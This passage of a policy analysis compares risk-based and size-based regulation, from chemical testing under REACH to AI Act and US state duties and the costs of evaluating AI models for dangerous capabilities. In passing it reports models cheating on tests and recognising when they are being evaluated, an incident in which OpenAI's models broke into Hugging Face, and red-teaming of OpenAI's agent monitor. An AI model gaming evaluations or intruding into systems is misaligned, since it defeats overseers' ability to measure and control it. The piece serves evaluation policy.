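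Hagiwara and colleagues also count the harm that continues while a regulator waits for results. In one of their invented scenarios, 350 million people are exposed to a chemical about which little is known. A rough test costs $5,000 and takes a year, while a more accurate one costs $5 million and takes five years. For a regulator that weighs health benefits against the cost of controls, the rough test brings a gain of about $7 billion and the accurate one a loss of about $2.3 billion. The accurate test produces a loss because the regulator could have reduced exposure immediately on the evidence it already had. If the regulator cannot act without a clear result, waiting for one does not delay anything it could have done sooner, and both tests are worth doing.

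The more accurate test is most useful for substances of intermediate risk. When the risk is very low or very high, both tests lead to the same decision, so the cheaper one is enough. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, has applied the framework to the choice between a five-day animal study that measures gene activity and a traditional assessment based on a two-year rodent study.

REACH partly follows this logic. Gabbert and Weikard (2010), in *A theory of chemicals regulation and testing*, ranked chemicals by "urgency to test", based on how much society could expect to gain from regulators' responses to the results. The ranking broadly supported REACH's priorities, but they concluded that REACH could improve these by considering the cost of tests and how far the results would change regulators' decisions. Yokota, Gray and colleagues (2004), in *Tiered Chemical Testing*, similarly found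 that whether to test further depends on people's exposure to a chemical and the cost of controlling it.

### Two 5-tonne substances

The value of a test can differ greatly from what a product earns. In an invented example, two substances each have annual sales of 5 tonnes and annual profits of €20,000. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 5%, those profits are worth about €154,000 today. One substance is used in a waterproofing spray for consumers, and the other aids a reaction inside sealed industrial equipment. Each has six business customers, which would have to spend €140,000 each to replace it. Withdrawing either substance would therefore cost society about €1 million in lost profits and replacement spending.

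Each substance has a 2% chance of being harmful to the lungs when inhaled. An inhalation study costs €100,000, detects 80% of harmful substances, and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones.

Half a million people use the spray each year. If the substance is harmful, it injures one user in 10,000, or 50 people a year. At €50,000 per injury, the harm is €2.5 million a year, or about €19.3 million over ten years. Withdrawing the substance would prevent this harm at a cost of €1 million, so H is about €18.3 million. The value of the test is

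0.02 × 0.8 × €18.3 million − 0.98 × 0.05 × €1 million ≈ €244,000

This is more than twice what the study costs. Without the study, the regulator should leave the substance on the market, because a 2% chance of preventing €19.3 million of harm does not justify a sure loss of €1 million.

Only 20 maintenance workers in the factory ever encounter the other substance. Even if each worker's risk is ten times that of a spray user, the expected harm is one injury every 50 years, or €1,000 a year and about €7,700 over ten years. That is too little to justify withdrawing a useful substance. The workers could wear masks, but even if the masks were free and the study were never wrong, the study would be worth only 2% of €7,700, or €154.

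| | Consumer spray | Closed process |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly volume | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Yearly profit | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| People exposed | 500,000 | 20 |
| Harm over ten years, if the substance is harmful | €19.3 million | €7,700 |
| Value of the €100,000 study | €244,000 | At most €154 |

Cost proportionality treats the two substances alike, because the study would cost either producer about two-thirds of its profits. Lawmakers would give up a net benefit of €144,000 on the spray if they exempted both producers, and would waste almost all of the €100,000 spent on the factory substance if they required the study from both.

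The result for the spray depends on uncertain numbers. The study would cost more than it is worth if the chance of harm were below about 1%. The same would be true if the results took five years to arrive, because people would keep using the spray in the meantime, reducing the study's value to about €89,000. The result for the factory substance is much more secure, since exposure would have to be hundreds of times higher to justify the study.

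Simple rules based on sales or tonnage have the advantage of not requiring p, which regulators rarely know before anyone has tested a substance. But regulators often know how people use a product, and in this example that is enough to tell the two cases apart. REACH already uses such information to determine which older low-volume substances qualify for the reduced data set.

### When do the two principles agree?

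A rule based on earnings leads to roughly the same choices as one based on risk if two conditions hold.

Exempting the products that earn the least works only if earnings track exposure. If every euro of profit came with the same number of exposed people, the least profitable products would also expose the fewest people. Among products with similar hazards, the exempted ones would then be those for which tests are worth the least. In the example, the spray exposes 25 people for each euro of yearly profit, while the factory substance exposes one person for every €1,000, so the ratios differ by a factor of 25,000.

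A small seller's worst case must also be small. Bradford's model assumes that the benefit of regulating a firm falls to zero as the firm's size does. This is reasonable for most chemicals, because a kilogram can give only so many people a harmful dose. But some products can do great harm in tiny amounts. If a rule prevents an expected harm of B even at the smallest scale, plus β for each unit sold, the threshold becomes

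S < (FC − B) ÷ (β − α)

In the earlier example, raising B to €60,000 lowers the threshold from 2,500 kilograms to 1,000. Once B reaches €100,000, the fixed cost of the tests, no producer is small enough to be exempt. This could apply to a laboratory that sells a dangerous microbe, because the microbe can multiply after an accident, and to the developer of an AI model that users can copy at almost no cost.

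B is an expected value, so it can be large even when a disaster is very unlikely. A one in 10,000 chance of €1 billion in damage adds €100,000 to B. If tests can detect the danger and somebody can then prevent it, that chance alone justifies €100,000 of testing, even for a firm that hasn't sold anything yet.

The conditions can also fail for products that earn a lot but expose few people. Accounting for exposure would reduce the burden on their producers, including large ones.

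When both conditions hold, the principles assign heavier duties to the same products, but they can still set those duties at different levels. Cost proportionality limits duties to what the producer can afford, while the value of information may justify a test that costs more than the product will ever earn in profit.

### What if the producer cannot pay?

Defenders of lighter duties object that the producer would withdraw the product rather than run this last kind of test, whereas a lighter duty would at least produce some evidence.

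Bradford accepts that closures are a cost but denies that they automatically justify an exemption. A firm should face the rule, even if it will not survive, when the benefits of regulating it exceed the costs, including the value society loses when the firm closes. Closing may also cost society less than complying, in which case the cost of closing is the one to count.

Small firms may be able to comply at a lower cost by merging, which weakens the case for exempting them. In one of Bradford's examples, five small firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that brings a benefit of 90 per firm, so exempting them is better if they stay separate. If they merged at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350 and the benefit would still be 450, so regulating them would bring a net gain of 50. Chemical companies can get some of this saving without merging, through joint registration.

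The objection would be right if the spray substance earned only €10,000 a year, making its profits over ten years worth about €77,000. The producer would withdraw it rather than pay €100,000 for a study. Society would lose the €77,000 and the €840,000 that customers would have to spend on replacing the substance, a total of €917,000. In return, it would avoid a 2% chance of €19.3 million in harm, worth about €386,000. Society would therefore be better off if the substance stayed on sale untested.

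But once the probability of harm reaches about 5%, the expected harm exceeds the €917,000, and withdrawing the substance is better than selling it untested. This assumes that customers switch to something safe. If they switch to another untested substance that is just as likely to damage their lungs, withdrawal prevents no harm and the replacement costs are wasted.

At the original 2%, the best outcome is still for someone to do the study, which would be worth about €249,000 to society, far more than it costs. Allowing for the chance that a positive result would end sales, the producer can expect profits of about €72,000, which is about €28,000 less than the study costs. The six customers would save far more than this shortfall by keeping the substance, and could cover it by paying less than €5,000 each. If they cannot agree on how to share it, public funds could cover it, since users of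 the spray also stand to gain.

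## How do AI laws lighten duties for smaller developers?

Under the EU's AI Act, a small company has to test a powerful model just as a large one does, though it can report the results in less detail. California, New York and Illinois apply their main safety duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller developer with an equally capable model has to give those states little more than basic information about the model and reports of serious incidents.

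### The AI Act's dividing line

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold. The factors it considers include a model's abilities, number of parameters and number of users, but not the developer's revenue or headcount.

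The legal text in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Article 55 contains no exception for small companies.

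The Act's preamble does mention size. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, a law firm's copy of the passage, states that duties for general-purpose models should be "commensurate and proportionate to the type of model provider", and that SMEs should have simplified ways to comply that do not involve "an excessive cost". The recital fully exempts only people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research. A start-up therefore could not avoid the duty to evaluate by being small, although a university group could be exempt because of its purpose. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles and do not let them cancel duties that the articles impose.

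The maximum fine for breaking these rules is also no lower for small companies. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, "whichever is higher", for developers of general-purpose models. The Act's lower cap for SMEs is in a different article, which covers matters such as high-risk systems, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million over a general-purpose model. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the actual fine, so it would probably not demand three-quarters of an honest start-up's turnover, but the start-up can't be sure of that when it decides whether to skip a test.

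### Shorter reports under the Code of Practice

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain what these duties involve. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs it agrees to identify its model's serious risks, evaluate the model for them, decide whether they are acceptable, and send the Commission's AI Office a report before release.

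The AI Act requires the code's reporting commitments to reflect differences in companies' size and capacity. Drafters first tried separate performance indicators for SMEs, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to the second draft. The final version of the chapter has simpler concessions, which also cover small mid-caps, companies that have recently outgrown the SME limits. Both groups may put less detail in their model reports, to the extent that their size and capacity require. They can also be exempted from some reporting commitments and can ask the AI Office for help arranging independent expert evaluations.

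Small signatories must still evaluate their models. Under the chapter, the depth of the assessment depends on the risk, and developers of any size may rely on some evaluations of earlier, similar models.

A less detailed report can still reduce what the regulator learns. The regulator loses nothing if a start-up leaves out a long description of its internal committees. But if the start-up reports that its model failed to carry out a cyberattack in testing, and omits that testers tried for only an afternoon with no special tools, the AI Office couldn't tell whether the model was harmless or just poorly tested. The Office can ask for more information or evaluate the model itself, but it first has to notice the omission.

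The code also offers small companies less legal certainty than it might seem to. To show that they comply, developers can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A small signatory that uses the simplified route could therefore still have to defend its choices.

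### What the digital omnibus changed

That regulation came out of the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to a Council of the European Union document, the Commission wanted to extend benefits for SMEs to small mid-caps, including simpler documentation and special consideration in penalties. The European Parliament and national governments agreed, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

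A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet below a set limit, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Most of the new relief applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

| Relief | Before the omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
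| Simplified quality management system | Micro firms without partner or linked companies | SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Lower cap on fines for most breaches | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Lower cap on fines for prohibited practices | SMEs | SMEs |

A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 146* calls it "one of the most costly obligations" in the Act and says micro firms may therefore comply in a simplified way, though this should not affect the level of protection. The omnibus extended this option to all SMEs to make compliance easier "for more innovators".

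The European Union's stated reason for easing duties on small mid-caps has more to do with growth. These companies tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar administrative burdens, and a company that outgrows the SME limits suddenly has to follow the rules for large enterprises. REACH creates the same problem at 10 tonnes, and French labour law does at 50 employees. The omnibus moves part of this jump in duties from 250 employees to 750, where fewer companies are likely to be close to the threshold.

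The reduction in fines can be large. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that breaks the rules on high-risk systems now faces a fine of at most €3 million, down from €15 million. If it uses AI in a way the Act prohibits, such as manipulating people into harming themselves, the maximum is still €35 million. An SME with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €2.8 million for the same offence.

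The new text is meant to stop companies from treating simpler procedures as permission to test less. Quality management must be proportionate to a company's size, but every company must keep to "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires. Whether this works will depend largely on the simplified documentation form, which the Commission must draw up. The Commission has time to get the form right, because the duties for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028.

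The European Union relaxed one duty for companies of all sizes, citing the extra burden on smaller enterprises as one reason. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must only take measures to support that understanding, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The omnibus did not change which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, what their developers must do, or the maximum fines those developers face. A small mid-cap that trains such a model gains nothing in that role from the new rules on documentation, quality management or fines.

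### California: from training cost to revenue

American lawmakers first tried to separate large developers from small ones by what they spend on training. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and costing over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them.

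A limit on training cost has little to do with what a company earns. The bill would have covered a start-up with no sales if investors had paid for a large enough training run. It valued computing at average market prices, so the limit would have exempted larger models as computing became cheaper. For example, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, which is over the limit. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs $69 million and the model is exempt.

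The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the compute threshold but replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on revenue. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, notes that most of the duties apply only to large developers.

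All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the report's required contents: the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. None of these items requires a safety test. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovery, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

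A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Its transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under this framework, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

Even for large developers, SB 53 creates a weaker evidence duty than the AI Act. The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, while SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and decide which results would be worrying, then requires them to follow the framework they wrote. A developer with a vague framework could comply with fairly little testing, although the public would be able to see this.

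The law sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but does not face these fines.

An earlier version of the bill set the line at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill's backers raised the line to $500 million and dropped the audits, among other changes, "to address opposition concerns". The new line was not based on an estimate of how much harm smaller developers could do. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that this may call for further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change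 them. The earlier version would have let the state's attorney general adjust them.

### New York and Illinois

New York first based its threshold on training cost, then switched to revenue before its law took effect. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, it exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also counted a model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million to train and was made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's output to match its abilities.

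Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. Davis Polk, a law firm, says the agreed amendments bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that large developers are now those with over $500 million in revenue. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

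The change spared companies from following two sets of definitions, but it also changed which companies count as large. A developer that has raised billions from investors but has few customers was large under New York's original law and is not under the amended one. Conversely, a software company with $2 billion in revenue that spent only $90 million on computing for its first frontier model would be large under the amended law but not under the original.

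Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further than the other two laws by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety frameworks and audits become compulsory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of advanced models operate in all of them.

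Congress could replace this standard. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress suspended the state laws and imposed duties only on large developers, smaller developers would have even fewer duties than they do now.

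### Two developers with equally capable models

Suppose two companies each train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the models are equally capable. One company has $50 million in yearly revenue and 100 employees, is not part of a larger group, and paid for the training run with investors' money. The other has $5 billion in yearly revenue. Both sell their models in the EU and in all three states.

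| Law | Developer with $50 million | Developer with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure; may send a less detailed report under the code | The same duties, with a full report |
| California's SB 53 | Publish basic information about the model; report critical incidents | Also publish a safety framework and the results of risk assessments |
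| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's law (from 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | Much the same as in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Write a safety plan, assess the model and hire an auditor | The same duties |

At $2 an hour, each training run cost about $417 million, so SB 1047 would have treated the two alike, and New York's original law would have counted both developers as large.

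Fines differ even more than duties. The smaller company's revenue is €42.5 million at €0.85 to the dollar, and its maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models is €15 million, or 35% of that revenue. The larger company's maximum is €127.5 million, but that is only 3% of its revenue. In California, the smaller company faces no civil penalty under SB 53. The larger one faces up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of its revenue and would matter little except through bad publicity.

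The smaller developer would become a large developer in the three states if a large group bought it, because the states count affiliates' revenue. Growth in its own sales could also make it one, but only after a delay. If its revenue reached $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028. By then, customers could have been using the model for a year without the company having to publish a risk assessment.

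If both companies had used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, their models would have fallen below the three states' compute threshold, and neither company would have any duties under these state laws. Both would still have to evaluate their models under the AI Act.

### Which rules waive evidence?

REACH requires less data for lower-volume substances and charges smaller companies lower fees. The AI Act is similar. Its compute threshold works like a tonnage band, since a model below it normally needs no evaluation for systemic risks, regardless of who developed it. Above the threshold, the developer's size affects only how it reports the evidence. The state laws add a second test based on the company, and a developer that doesn't meet it is exempt from most of the evidence duty.

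| Concession to smaller companies | What it removes | Does the evidence duty remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified forms and quality management (AI Act) | Paperwork for high-risk systems | Yes, provided the forms still ask for test results |
| Lower cap on fines (AI Act, mainly high-risk systems) | Part of the possible penalty | Yes, but a company loses less by ignoring it |
| Less detailed model reports (Code of Practice) | Some reporting to the AI Office | Yes, but the regulator may see less of the evidence |
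| $500 million revenue line (California, New York, Illinois) | Safety frameworks and published risk assessments, plus audits in Illinois | No |

A revenue threshold like SB 53's would be unusual in chemicals law. Under REACH, the firm in the earlier example, with 30 employees and a 2,000-tonne solvent, gets a large discount on its registration fee but must supply the same toxicity studies as a multinational that makes the same amount. If REACH were modelled on SB 53, the firm would not have to supply the studies, because its sales are only €4 million a year.

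Such an exemption might do less damage in chemicals than in AI. If a multinational makes the same solvent as a small firm, its hazard studies also apply to the small firm's product. Two AI models built with the same amount of compute can have different capabilities, so the $5 billion company's risk assessment is not a reliable guide to the $50 million company's model.

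## What does it cost to evaluate an AI model for dangerous capabilities?

An automated test of an AI model often costs a few hundred dollars, and long ones can cost a few thousand. Evaluations become expensive when they need people, such as experts who probe the model, participants in trials, or outside assessors who spend months inside a company. A package that includes all of these is roughly estimated to cost $2.6 million for one model. A developer that spends over $100 million on training can easily afford that, but many start-ups earn less than that in a year.

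### Question sets and agent tasks

The cheapest evidence comes from automated question sets, in which software sends the model hundreds or thousands of questions and marks the answers. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. *TraceBench* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with $0.30 and $1.20 for MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model.

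Suppose a tester asks 5,000 questions four times each, with 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each time. That makes 10 million tokens of input and 40 million of output, which with GPT-5.5 costs

10 × $5 + 40 × $30 = $1,250

Running a set of test questions with MiniMax-M2.7 costs $51. Writing the questions takes experts much longer than running them, but testers can reuse them until the best models answer nearly all of them correctly.

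Agent tests show more about what a model can do. The tester gives the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Most published costs come from tests of ordinary skills, but they are a reasonable guide to the cost of testing dangerous ones, because the cost depends mainly on the length of the task and the price of the model.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and about $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. A single task cost between 8 cents with DeepSeek's R1 and $32 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

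Longer tasks cost more. One run of *FutureSim* (2026), in which agents respond to a replay of world events, cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through a harder set of software problems at more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Thirty passes during development would cost $66,000. Agents that run their own experiments also need computing power for those experiments. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, could cost over $300 for the model and another $360 for processor time.

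A model may fail a task once and succeed the next time, so testers repeat each task. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, has 47 simulated cases, which each model attempts three times. The 141 attempts cost about $202 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or $1.44 each.

### How many attempts are enough?

Three attempts can easily miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by an AI security company, points out that the main barrier to an attack may then be the cost of running the model enough times. If a model succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

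1 − (1 − q)^k

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs 29 attempts if q, the chance of success on each attempt, is 10%, and 299 if q is 1%. At $1.44 an attempt, 299 attempts cost $431. At $32 an attempt, they cost about $9,600 for one task and $957,000 for a set of 100 tasks.

An attacker needs only one success, which at a 1% success rate takes an average of 100 attempts and costs $3,200. The attack is therefore affordable, even though a reported success rate of 1% may sound reassuring.

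Improving the model's instructions and tools can raise its success rate, and often costs less than paying for more attempts. Suppose an engineer costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, or about $5,800 a week. If a week of the engineer's work raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the computing cost for the 100 tasks falls from $957,000 to $93,000. A small developer without such an engineer may have to choose between a very large computing bill and a test that misses the ability.

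### Experts and trial participants

The main cost of red-teaming, in which experts look for weaknesses, is staff time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. At $300,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $35,000. An equally long search for dangerous capabilities in a model should cost about the same.

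Larger projects cost several hundred thousand dollars. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, lists $200,000 for Apart Research, which is running a six-month task force on manipulation by AI models, and $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office.

Tests of hacking ability can also require expensive materials. The company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because governments bid up the price. A benchmark with 20 such flaws would therefore cost $1–2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead, which would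 save money but could put real systems at risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which novices may simulate the main steps towards a biological weapon, with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

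A laboratory trial with 150 people might cost about $1 million. This estimate assumes 40 paid hours for each participant at $30 an hour ($180,000), space and materials at $2,000 a person ($300,000), and 20 months of staff time ($500,000). Detecting smaller effects would cost more, because halving the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect requires about four times as many participants. With 600 people and the same staff, the cost would rise to $2.4 million.

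### Outside assessment over months

Some risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its models, and testers cannot learn this from the model alone. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and private information from the companies, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026).

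METR's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) says that each of its three main areas of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026. Dividing the risk assessment amount among the four companies gives $1.25 million each. Dividing the total for all three areas gives $3.75 million each, which may be closer to the full cost, since the report also drew on research into capabilities and monitoring. Both figures are estimates based on what METR hoped to raise. METR later announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, for a wider range of projects.

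Computing costs would add to these figures. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses a significant number of free tokens from them. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A small developer would have to give assessors similar free access to its own model or pay for the computing, and its staff would have to spend time answering questions.

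Outside assessment is also becoming a continuing expense. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources.

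### Which costs recur?

A developer's yearly cost can be written as

yearly cost = B + n × (t × k × c + h) + A

where

- B is the cost of building and updating tests
- n is the number of models the developer tests that year
- t is the number of tasks, k the number of attempts at each, and c the computing cost of an attempt
- h is the cost of staff, red-teamers and trial participants for each model
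- A is the cost of outside assessment

A test costs the same to build however many models it is used on, but it needs replacing once it becomes too easy for newer models. Most of the tasks in METR's original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less. By late 2025 the best models could complete many of them, so METR began building longer ones. Suppose a tester pays three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 50 tasks, to measure how hard the tasks are. That costs $120,000 if each attempt takes eight hours and $1.2 million if each takes 80.

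More capable models also take longer to assess because their results are harder to trust. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Testers then have to read records of what the model did rather than rely on the score.

A developer with a weak model can avoid many of these costs. If the model cannot answer basic questions about pathogens even after a serious attempt to draw out its knowledge, a laboratory trial is unlikely to change anyone's decision. Staged testing therefore makes the cost depend partly on risk, because a developer pays for expensive tests only when the results of cheaper ones justify them.

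The number of releases matters most for the cost of evaluations that involve people. Repeating a question set for a minor update costs very little, but running a $1 million trial four times a year costs $4 million. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers can avoid some of this cost by relying on evaluations of earlier, similar models.

### The dispute over the AI Act's costs

The first official estimates for the AI Act covered little of this work. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021 with a supporting study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news report, the study put the cost of compliance at 17% of investment in AI, or €29,277 a year for a system that costs about €170,000 to develop. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and €71,400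 a year to maintain it.

These figures soon became the basis for much larger ones. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presented a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal. The report predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that an SME using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. The €400,000 figure is almost exactly the earlier study's highest cost for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for one year.

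CEPS (2021) responded to clarify the figures, which came from its own study. Most of the proposed duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be a small minority. If a tenth of AI investment went into such systems, an overhead of 17% on that tenth would add 1.7% to total investment costs, far too little to explain a fall of almost 20%. A company that already had a quality management system would also pay less than one without. Another analysis, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised both the Commission's figures and the think tank's.

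The dispute has continued. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats the old total and cites a 2025 German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, over €200,000 of it for certification and €100,000 for staff. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the yearly cost of following the Act's technical standards at about €200,000 or more for SMEs. Both estimates concern high-risk systems, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon.

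The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) is more relevant because it looked at general-purpose models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The nonprofit estimated that complying with the European Parliament's proposed rules, the strictest then under negotiation, would cost 0.07–1.34% of the total investment in a model. For a €50 million investment, the upper figure is €670,000. The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, but said it had chosen assumptions that pushed the estimate up. Continuous outside assessment could raise costs above this range.

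### One package, three developers

The table prices a package of tests for one model, using the estimates above. It assumes that the tests themselves already exist.

| Part of the package | Assumptions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | $1,250 of computing and one month of staff time | $26,000 |
| Agent tasks | 100 tasks, 50 attempts each at $10, and four months of staff time | $150,000 |
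| Expert red-teaming | Six months of staff time | $150,000 |
| Human trial | 150 people in a laboratory | $980,000 |
| Outside assessment | One year, at the lower estimate | $1,250,000 |
| Total | | $2,556,000 |

The first three parts, which a developer could do in-house, together cost $326,000. Computing makes up about 16% of that, so a start-up saves little if its model is cheap to run. But if testers needed 300 attempts at each agent task instead of 50, and each attempt cost $32 instead of $10, the in-house tests would cost about $1.2 million, most of it for computing.

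Suppose three developers each pay for the same package. The first is a frontier laboratory, a developer of the most advanced models, with $5 billion in yearly revenue. This is a cautious figure for a leading company. Air Street Press' *The state of AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $12 billion by August 2025, and that Anthropic's was approaching $5 billion. The second developer has $50 million in yearly revenue, and the third is a start-up with $1 million that adapts an open-weight model. The two larger developers train with 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations respectively, at the same $2 an hour per chip as in the previous section.

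| | Frontier laboratory | Mid-sized developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $417 million | $42 million | $200,000 |
| Yearly revenue | $5 billion | $50 million | $1 million |
| In-house tests, share of training cost | 0.08% | 0.8% | 163% |
| In-house tests, share of revenue | 0.007% | 0.7% | 33% |
| Full package, share of training cost | 0.6% | 6% | 1,280% |
| Full package, share of revenue | 0.05% | 5% | 256% |

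Both larger developers can afford the in-house tests. The full package is a noticeable expense for the mid-sized developer, and no start-up of this size could pay for it without outside money.

### When does the cost become prohibitive?

Any cut-off is partly a matter of judgement. If a company has a 10% profit margin, tests that cost 5% of revenue would take half its profit. The table shows how much revenue a company needs to keep the cost to 5% of revenue, or to a much easier 1%.

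| Tests in a year | Cost | Revenue needed at 5% | Revenue needed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house tests, one model | $326,000 | $6.5 million | $33 million |
| Full package, one model | $2.6 million | $51 million | $256 million |
| Full package, four models with one outside assessment | $6.5 million | $130 million | $648 million |

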